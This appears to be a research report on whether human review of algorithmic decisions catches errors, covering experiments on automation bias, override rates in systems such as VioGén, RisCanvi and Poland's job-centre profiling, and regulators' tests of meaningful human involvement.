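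Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found the selective pattern in studies of ordinary citizens, but not when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade, and it might be absent in agencies that haven't had a scandal.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *'Just like I thought'* (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive-policing system. Officers trusted and followed those that agreed with their professional intuition. Such an officer could stop a bad recommendation that seemed odd, but would probably approve one that matched a mistaken hunch.

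The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals respond to discriminatory AI advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

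Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Their choices had favoured women without AI, but favoured men with the generic AI. Yet participants often ignored the advice, although most would have earned more by always following it. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time.

The Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI, while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. Both are correct, because advice that overseers largely ignore can still shift the overall outcome if it always pushes in the same direction.

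Participants in an American hiring experiment agreed more closely with biased advice than those in the Commission's experiment. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, their choices reflected the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no better reason than the recommendation to choose one over another. In the Commission's experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so participants had other grounds for choosing.

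### The trial in Dane County

The strongest evidence from real decisions comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which is a written promise to return, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

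In the trial described in Imai and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. The numbers determined whether the judge saw the PSA, which made the assignment effectively random. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. Assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

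*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases and reports how often the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation.

| PSA recommendation | Judge decided differently without seeing it | Judge decided differently after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
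| Either | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Judges who saw the PSA's cash bail recommendations rejected nearly half of them, but judges who never saw the recommendations disagreed with even more. The rejection rate alone therefore does not show careful scrutiny, because much of the apparent overriding reflected decisions judges would have made anyway. Seeing the PSA increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points and left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged, at about 25%.

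It is harder to establish whether the decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment still lets researchers compare the groups' errors. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom 800 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges give a bond to 700 of the 800 in one group and 720 in the other, they have unnecessarily imposed bail on 100 people in the first group and 80 in the second. The difference is 20, and it would still be 20 if the true number were 780 or 850, provided it was the same in both groups. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference without knowing the true number, by counting the people in each group who received a bond and behaved well. They can directly count the opposite error, which is giving a bond to someone who then gets into trouble.

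Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, and would have tended to impose cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but models have improved so much since 2024 that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

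Human judgement improved on the algorithm in Dane County but made the results worse in the face-matching experiments. A plausible reason is that the judges had information that the PSA did not use, including defendants' ties to the community, while the volunteers saw only the two photographs that the software had compared.

The result also has limits. Judges who saw the PSA in some cases might have learned to think in its terms, which would make the two groups more alike. One county's judges may not be typical, although *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, which *Triage Score* (2026) uses, recorded all the information judges had when they decided, which should make it easier to learn why they depart from the recommendation.

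### Warnings and explanations

Warnings that a machine may be wrong usually don't specify when. Hua and colleagues report that people in Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) followed labels from a fictitious algorithm even when told to ignore them. In the Commission's experiment, researchers gave participants a more specific warning that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants relied on it as much as on the fair one. These results cast doubt on the written warnings that Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores.

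Explanations have a similar record. The Commission's participants could see how much each characteristic, including gender, contributed to an applicant's grade. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations didn't affect officers' trust. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants couldn't identify and improve wrong recommendations. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports that people didn't learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

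These explanations all described how the algorithm worked or which factors it used, but none gave the reviewer an independent source to check, such as the payroll record that would have exposed a false Robodebt. The results are therefore weaker evidence against explanations that identify a document for the caseworker to obtain.

Showing reviewers a system's confidence level can help. Mueller and colleagues gave one group a face recognition system's similarity score and another only its verdict of "match" or "mismatch". The groups were about equally good at telling faces apart, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". They also became overconfident about pairs with borderline similarity scores.

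Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores from reviewers. In their experiment, participants rated a candidate with a randomly assigned score of 98 as looking more like the suspect than one with a score of 84 (4.2 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale). The score did not affect which candidate they finally identified, but a randomly assigned criminal record did. Candidates whose profile mentioned similar past crimes received 51% of the mistaken identifications, when an even split would have given them a third.

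The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Mueller and colleagues used real scores from a very accurate system, so the scores contained useful information, and the main alternative was a verdict without a score. Stewart and Kukucka deliberately used meaningless scores. Hiding the score makes sense when the reviewer should give an independent opinion. If the agency insists on showing a result, a score seems better than the word "match". The case for hiding criminal records during the comparison is stronger, because the records don't help anyone compare two faces.

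### Training and selection

Facial examiners consistently do better than untrained people at comparing faces, but that doesn't prove training is the reason. White and colleagues note that people with a talent for faces may have chosen the job or stayed in it, and that examiners also get feedback and discuss cases with coworkers. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the benefits found in research on training are small and inconsistent.

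Testing people before giving them the job looks more promising. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues gave seven super-recognisers the passport office's candidate-list test. The super-recognisers scored 76%, which was not statistically different from the examiners' 69%. But belonging to a skilled group doesn't guarantee that an individual will do well. In Phillips and colleagues' experiment, each specialist group, including the examiners, had at least one member who did worse than the median student.

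Laws that require a "trained" reviewer, such as Utah's and the EU AI Act, have a weakness because an agency can comply by sending everyone on a course without finding out who is good at the task. A test with known answers would identify those officers, as well as the ones who should not be reviewing matches.

Expertise doesn't remove bias either. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another, researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search, and examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top.

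### A second reviewer

Phillips and colleagues found that combining several people's judgments improved accuracy. Averaging the ratings of two super-recognisers raised the median AUC from 0.83 to 0.98, and averaging those of four examiners typically eliminated errors. But these people worked separately and gave graded ratings. An agency that asks each reviewer only for a yes or no loses some of that information.

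Howard and colleagues' volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's, yet a label from a human influenced them as much as one from a computer. A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's answer is in the same position as these volunteers. This supports the stronger reading of the AI Act's two-person rule, under which each reviewer reaches a conclusion without relying on the other's. It also suggests why three approvals in Detroit could add so little protection for Porcha Woodruff if each reviewer knew the previous one's conclusion.

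Discussing a case together does not fully replace judging it separately. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which pairs who worked together did better than individuals, but no better than their stronger member or than would be expected if the two people's errors were independent.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Participants in Hua and colleagues' study had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's, but they still abandoned some correct answers. On the six pairs of faces that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its starting level, depending on how long participants had seen the faces. People who had guessed were the most likely to switch. When the system was wrong, participants changed 33% of their guesses but only 7% of the answers they had called definite.

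The experiment doesn't establish that deciding before seeing the system's answer is useless, because every participant did so and no group saw the answer from the start. The photographs had also disappeared by the time participants reconsidered, whereas a police examiner could look again.

An agency could make better use of the reviewer's first answer by recording it and not letting the reviewer quietly replace it. Cases where that answer disagreed with the software could then go to a specialist. If reviewers were as inaccurate as Hua and colleagues' volunteers, about a third of all cases would go to the specialist, and the software would have been right in most of them. More accurate reviewers would refer fewer cases. The procedure would still miss every case in which the reviewer and the software independently made the same mistake.

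### From the laboratory to an arrest

Police reviewers may be more careful than volunteers because a mistake could send someone to jail. But the Commission's participants rejected good advice and accepted bad advice even though their pay depended on their choices. Agencies also cannot assume that their staff are more skilled. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government audit, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face searches had completed the training and that untrained users at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

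The frequency of errors also differs. In many tests, half of the pairs are false, so participants expect mistakes. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which people missed a quarter of the false pairs when half of all pairs were false, but nearly half of the false pairs when only 10% of all pairs were false. An officer whose software is usually right could become less watchful for the same reason. But for an examiner working through a long candidate list, nearly every face is wrong, so results from one job may not apply to the other.

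Laboratory tasks are easier than police work in some ways, because the photographs are clearer and the candidate lists are shorter than the list of 73 in Woodruff's case. They are harder in other ways, because participants often have only seconds and can use only the faces. The face-matching experiments therefore measure how well people confirm a resemblance rather than how well they investigate a crime.

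## Records from working systems: how often officials depart from the output

In a working agency, unlike in an experiment, usually nobody knows which outputs are wrong. Agencies can more easily supply an override rate.

An override rate sets a maximum on how many errors reviewers catch, but the actual number may be lower. Reviewers can't stop more wrong outputs than the number of outputs they change, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the share of outputs that are wrong. The table applies this limit to two systems described below.

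| Override rate | Highest possible catch rate if 5% of outputs are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58% (Polish job centres) | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 5% (Spanish police) | 100% | 50% | 25% |

A very low override rate is therefore bad news unless the software is almost always right.

### VioGén and the police in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and a formula weighs the answers to assign a risk level. The level determines how closely police protect the woman and monitor the man. Judges may also consider it when she asks for a restraining order. An inaccurate level can leave a woman unprotected or lead police to monitor a man who poses little danger.

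Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. The figure comes from a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure ten years later, for an investigation that appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers' behaviour may have stayed the same even though the form changed in the meantime, or officials may have repeated an old number. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cautions that Eticas had only limited data.

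Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The current protocol, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), has applied since 30 June 2025 and keeps this rule. It describes the officer as making the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but an officer who thinks a score is too high must wait for a later reassessment to lower it. At the first assessment, the catch rate for scores that are too high is therefore zero, however carefully the officer reads the file. The rule makes sense if leaving a woman unprotected is the worse mistake, but the man gets no benefit from human review at that stage.

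According to Interior Ministry figures, about 14% of the women whom VioGén rated low-risk, or 140 of every 1,000, later reported further harm. As a rough estimate, if officers raised the level for 50 of every 1,000 such women, and all 50 were among those 140, they would have caught only about 36% of the cases. That share could be higher if officers raise low scores more often than other scores. Later harm also doesn't prove that a low score was wrong.

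The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The system had put 55 of them in the two lowest risk categories. The ministry replied that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. It declined to release the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007.

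Despite the 55 cases, the scores seem to have some connection with the risk of homicide. If they were unrelated to it, the share of the 98 women with low scores should have been roughly the same as the share among all active cases. According to Eticas, between 87% and 94% of active cases were in the two lowest categories each year from 2015 to 2021, but only 56% of the 98 women had low scores. The comparison is imprecise because the 98 cases cover a longer period and police protection may have prevented some killings of women with higher scores.

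Lobna Hemid's case illustrates what an officer might have added to VioGén's rating. Her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in January 2022. VioGén rated her low-risk, police accepted the rating, and he killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told reporters that police had not interviewed them. In another case, a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record, although the hearing was meant to be a separate check on the police assessment. Her husband killed her about a month later.

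The 95% figure understates how much officers affect the result, because they choose the answers that produce the score. For example, they must judge whether a man's jealousy was extreme. The protocol also lets police complete the form repeatedly within 72 hours and keeps only the last version as definitive. An officer who disagrees with a score could therefore gather more information, change some answers and accept the new score, and the record might show no override.

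Workload may make officers less likely to look for that information. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their work. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

The ministry's 2025 protocol abolished the lowest risk category, "risk not appreciated", leaving "low" as the lowest level. Individual officers could not make this correction themselves. The ministry made it partly because some women in the abolished category later suffered serious attacks.

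### RisCanvi and prisoners in Catalonia

RisCanvi, used in Catalonia's prisons, estimates several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Euronews (2024) reports that when a prisoner applies for parole, the judge receives a file that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, and that the system had affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

Prison staff in Catalonia don't have to agree with RisCanvi's result, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. This is too vague to calculate even a maximum catch rate. It also doesn't show how often staff would have reached the same conclusion without RisCanvi. In the Dane County trial, judges who never saw the recommendation still made decisions that matched it 70% of the time.

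Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, staff who overrode it more often could keep more people in prison without making better predictions.

The outcome data have gaps that make this hard to test. Most results in Dribia's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), an audit of the tool, count only reoffending that appears in the prison service's own records. Someone who commits another crime without getting caught is counted as not having reoffended. When a judge refuses parole, nobody learns whether the prisoner would have reoffended if released.

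An override rate also leaves out cases with no output to override. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time. Staff had either never assessed them or not renewed the assessment within the six-month limit.

*El Estado algorítmico*, a study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight duty in the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. The high rates at which officials agree with these tools are a good reason to worry, but they aren't enough to support that conclusion. The duty doesn't apply until December 2027, and officials who properly review the output of an accurate tool could also agree with it at a high rate.

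### Poland's job centres and the cost of disagreeing

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their answers to questions from staff. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right to appeal. The system withheld help rather than imposing a penalty, so it wasn't coercive in the way an arrest is, but its records of what reviewers did are unusually detailed.

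*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that staff changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of them had done so at least once, which means that many knew how to use the option. Approval of the software does not explain the low rate either, since 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

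The procedure discouraged staff from changing a profile. Staff who wanted to change one had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change, which the ministry could then inspect. Accepting the profile took no extra time and attracted no attention. The interviews also left little time for anyone to notice a mistake. They lasted an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question that staff had to ask.

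As in Spain, the override rate did not count the decisions that staff made before the software produced a result. The form asked why someone had trouble finding work but had no answer for homelessness. Some staff ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others decided that homeless people belonged in the third profile and made sure they were put there, whatever the automatic score. Staff can therefore use a lot of discretion even when the override rate is low, including in ways that harm the person.

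Counsellors could not fix some problems by changing individual profiles, because the same rule would still apply to the next person. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the law that authorised it and found differences that affected people's rights. They attributed these differences largely to decisions by the ministry and the employment service. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 on procedural data protection grounds, and the government withdrew it the following year.

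The British Home Office appears to have built a similar imbalance into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a tool that recommends which cases immigration enforcement officials should pursue. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals and other documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. The documents suggested that officials who reject a recommendation have to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who accept it click a button and confirm that other records are up to date.

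The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules and helps officials prioritise their work, and that a person reviews every recommendation. But a person who reviews every case can still have a reason to avoid rejecting recommendations, because rejecting them takes longer. Written explanations for rejections can also help managers find faults in the software, but managers have no comparable record of why officials thought the recommendations they accepted were right. The reported documents describe the procedure but not how often officials reject recommendations, so they don't establish how much requiring explanations only for rejections affects decisions.

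### The American detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain someone during immigration proceedings. The tool's recommendations are based on the danger a person might pose to the public and the risk that they will fail to appear. It originally could recommend either detention or release, but Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed it in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release.

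Civil liberties lawyers in New York challenged the local ICE office's detention practices in 2020. According to their complaint, which used the agency's own data, the office released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. In March 2020, a federal judge ordered the office to make individual decisions about detention.

The drop can't be due only to the software, because the government's detention policy also became much stricter in 2017. But the software change makes the tool's override rate nearly meaningless. Suppose officers detain 97 of 100 low-risk people. Their override rate would be 97% if the software recommended releasing all 100, but 3% if it recommended detaining them all. An agency can therefore make its officers look more or less independent by changing the software's recommendations, even if the officers'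 decisions stay the same.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Judges have more freedom than job centre staff to ignore a recommendation. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. If the score was low or moderate, the judge had to either release the defendant without money bail or give a reason for not doing so.

Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges departed from that default more often than not. The law changed how they set bail at first but only slightly increased the number of people released, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly with the extra releases.

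In Kentucky, judges who overrode the default usually imposed money bail on defendants who would otherwise have been released without it, so human review often made the state's action harsher. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that white defendants gained more than Black defendants from the new default, partly because judges in whiter counties followed it more. Judges were also more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

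Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends across Kentucky's regions. Albright studied the bail that judges set rather than who stayed in jail. This difference helps reconcile the two results, because some people who receive money bail can pay it and go home.

Virginia used a risk score in sentencing people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. The score estimated how likely they were to reoffend, and a low score came with a recommendation for an alternative to prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences for those with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending.

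Young defendants would have been hurt most if judges had followed the scores closely. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it raised their scores, but judges often treat it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. Judges therefore gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied.

If the only question is who will reoffend, many of those departures were mistakes. But a sentence also depends on how much punishment the offender deserves, which the score didn't measure. Calculating a catch rate for these sentences would first require deciding what counts as a wrong output.

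### Allegheny County and the faulty scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see whether officials noticed wrong outputs in real cases. Allegheny County's child welfare office uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 using county records, and a call screener decides whether the office should investigate the family.

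For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares these with the correctly calculated scores and reports that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even for high scores that screeners could override only with a supervisor's approval.

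The screeners' catch rate was higher than their wrongful override rate, which is the condition for review to reduce the share of wrong actions. They seem to have caught errors without knowing about the fault. Like the judges in Dane County, they plausibly had information the tool did not use, such as what the caller had told them about the child.

The study measures whether screeners departed from scores the software had miscalculated. It can't show whether they were right about each family, because a correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction. If the office doesn't investigate, it may also never find out whether the child was in danger.

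A separate study by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the screeners' decisions reduced the racial gap in investigations. The share of Black children whose cases were investigated was 9 percentage points higher than the share of white children, and it would have been 20 points higher if the tool had decided alone. In Kentucky, departures from the default widened the racial gap in bail decisions. Officials departed often in both places, so how often they override the output doesn't predict who will benefit.

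### Live face recognition in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, then academics at the University of Essex, watched the Metropolitan Police test live face recognition and published their report in 2019. They followed each alert from the software to the street, and 42 of the alerts they observed were suitable for analysis.

| What happened to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected it as not credible | 16 |
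| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was right | 8 |

Officers rejected 38% of the alerts, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped (64%) were not the people on the watchlist.

The catch rate is harder to calculate because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected. If all 16 alerts were wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, or 53%, leaving out the four people they lost. Review would then have reduced the share of wrong alerts from 79% to 64%, and a police force with this record would still stop the wrong person more often than the right one. If some of the rejected alerts were right, the officers did worse.

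The Metropolitan Police's more recent figures are far better. In its report on the year to September 2025, the force counted 2,077 alerts from more than three million faces. Ten of the alerts were false, which is about 0.5% of alerts, or roughly one for every 300,000 faces. The force made 962 arrests after these deployments.

The improvement probably comes more from the software than from the reviewers. If 99.5% of alerts are right before anyone looks at them, an officer who accepts every alert will almost always be right. Ten errors are too few to show much about how well officers catch them. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said this was not statistically significant, but it is still a reason to keep counting errors by ethnicity.

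Fussey and Murray were independent observers who recorded what happened to rejected alerts and to people who disappeared into the crowd, while the recent totals come from the police force itself. To estimate from those totals what share of false alerts reviewers caught, an outsider would need to know how many false alerts officers dismissed before stopping anyone, and how the force classified alerts when it never confirmed the person's identity.

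### Mobile Fortify and identity documents

American immigration officers can photograph someone's face with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that searches government records for a match. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology* that the Department of Homeland Security's latest AI inventory lists more than 200 uses of AI, including face recognition that ICE uses to confirm identities. At least 23 of these involve biometric identification.

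Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in October 2025 that ICE had told the committee an apparent match in the app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

Thompson's statement is a second-hand account of what ICE told the committee. If it is accurate, the rule would reverse the purpose of human review, because a birth certificate is independent evidence that could reveal a false match. An officer might reasonably want to check a document, since it could be forged or borrowed, but a rule that lets the officer disregard it would discourage that check. The rule could also lead officers to treat an innocent person's proof as a sign of fraud, as happened to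 Jason Killinger in Reno.

The department has defended Mobile Fortify as lawful, saying that it uses a high matching threshold and searches a limited set of immigration records. A high threshold makes false matches rarer, but those that remain are harder to spot. It also cannot correct a record that gives the wrong immigration status for the right person.

Testimony in an Oregon lawsuit suggests that the app's matches are not definitive. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that an officer scanned one woman twice and the app returned two different names, at least one of which must have been wrong. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why an officer needs to be able to reject a match.

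Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026 over its immigration enforcement, including its use of the app. In February 2026, a federal judge in the Oregon case restricted warrantless immigration arrests. The order addressed the grounds for arrest rather than the app's accuracy.

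## Proposed tests of meaningful review and objections to them

Laws that require "meaningful" review rarely specify what an officer needs beyond permission to reject a match, though two data protection regulators have tried to.

### What the Spanish and British regulators ask

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), looks at four things:

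- The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome. A prison officer who passes a risk prediction to a judge doesn't count, because the officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision.
- The reviewer needs enough training to dispute the output, including knowledge of what the system does badly.
- The reviewer should be independent and diligent. An employer can undermine this by limiting how many outputs staff may dispute, or by making disputes costly for them.
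- The reviewer needs the means to do the job, which include the relevant information, suitable software, enough time, and a chance to step in before the decision takes effect.

As an example of inadequate time, the AEPD describes someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists similar criteria in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance adds that a human must apply these criteria to every decision, so an agency can't rely on spot checks, and that the agency should record how the human took part.

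In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO applies its test to employers whose software rates job applicants red, amber or green. Most of the employers said the software only supported their decisions. If a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. A benefits office could similarly review large debts carefully and approve small ones with little scrutiny.

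The regulators seem to differ on what information a reviewer needs. The ICO mentions the data "on which the decision was based". The AEPD also includes facts that the system did not use but the reviewer considers necessary, which could make a large difference to someone with an alibi.

Neither document binds a court. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the ICO's final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. Both documents also concern general data protection law rather than policing. However, the British provision for police, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now uses the same phrase, "no meaningful human involvement", so a court could borrow the ICO's criteria.

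### What an outsider can check

An agency can easily claim that its reviewers are diligent. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the standard inconsistently. An inspector could test the agency's claim in five ways.

| Check | What the inspector would ask for | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | Logs of when the reviewer opened and closed each file | An open file doesn't prove that anyone read it |
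| Access to the source evidence | The records that the reviewer could open, and those they did open | The reviewer may have opened a record without considering it |
| Recorded reasons | Reasons for approvals as well as rejections | Staff can paste the same sentence into every case |
| Cost of rejecting | The steps, time and scrutiny that follow each choice | Managers can discourage rejections without writing anything down |
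| Planted errors | The share of deliberately wrong outputs that reviewers stop | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

The ICO's audit advice, *Human review*, recommends manageable caseloads and a log of the cases in which a reviewer overrode the system, with reasons. It also recommends logging reviewers' decisions more generally, which is important because rubber-stamping happens when reviewers approve the system's output, and a log of overrides leaves those cases out.

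Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how an agency can discourage reviewers from rejecting a system's output. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) reports that the state wanted software to draft rulings and cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with a draft only has to sign it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. As in Poland's job centres, this puts pressure on staff to agree. The agency could reduce that pressure by also investigating a random sample of approvals. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) reports the ICO's advice that reviewers should feel confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system.

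### Planting errors

Planting errors is the most direct of the five checks because it measures how often the reviewer catches wrong outputs. The agency slips outputs it knows are wrong into the reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer stops. The ICO's audit advice lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option, not a requirement.

For a planted-error test to be fair, the agency should also track how reviewers handle outputs it knows are right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would stop every planted error. The planted errors should be as difficult as real ones, and rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them. If a reviewer approves a planted match, someone has to intercept it before police arrest the person in the photograph.

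Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers stop 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72%. If they stop 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. However, if one case in 100 contains a planted error, a test with 200 planted errors requires 20,000 cases. British police run more face searches than that every month, so a national test is realistic, but a small force would struggle to test its own reviewers this way.

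Risk scores are harder to test because nobody can say in advance whether a prediction about a particular person is wrong. An agency could still plant miscalculated scores as a test, similar to those a software fault produced in Allegheny County.

### An officer with four minutes

Suppose a British police officer has four minutes to review the results of a face search for a burglar. The screen displays a CCTV still and ten candidates. The officer can approve the top candidate with one click, but must write an explanation to reject the match. The system doesn't show where any of the candidates were on the night of the burglary. If the officer approves the match, colleagues will arrest that candidate.

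If properly trained, the officer might pass the ICO's test, since they can change the outcome before the arrest and consider the photographs behind the match. They would probably fail the AEPD's test, because they cannot get the alibi information the case needs.

Four minutes is enough to compare some faces carefully but not to phone an employer and wait for an answer. It also favours approval, because if the explanation for a rejection takes two minutes to write, the officer has only two minutes left to examine the match.

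Suppose the force plants 100 false matches and its officers reject 60. In the other 40, the faces look the same even to a careful reviewer, but half of those people have an alibi police could easily confirm. Giving officers more time with the photographs would leave the share rejected at 60%, while giving them the alibi information could raise it to 80%. The force would have to plant realistic alibi records along with the faces to measure that improvement.

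### Whether reviewers can do the job

Green doubts that better definitions of "meaningful" will fix these policies. Permission to override an algorithm doesn't help if people's overrides tend to make decisions worse, and explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. People also struggle to weigh the output against other considerations. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight.

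Green also objects that human review makes flawed tools look safe. In Loomis, for instance, the Wisconsin court was worried about COMPAS but allowed judges to see its scores as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. Green considers this circular, because the scores are pointless unless they improve sentencing, which they can do only by changing some sentences.

Green would require an agency to explain in writing, before using an algorithm, why it suits the decision and is trustworthy, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would run experiments first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

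The best reply is that reviewers can improve on an algorithm when they have information that it lacks, as the call screeners in Allegheny County and the judges in Dane County probably did. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight and calls the extent of the improvement an open question.

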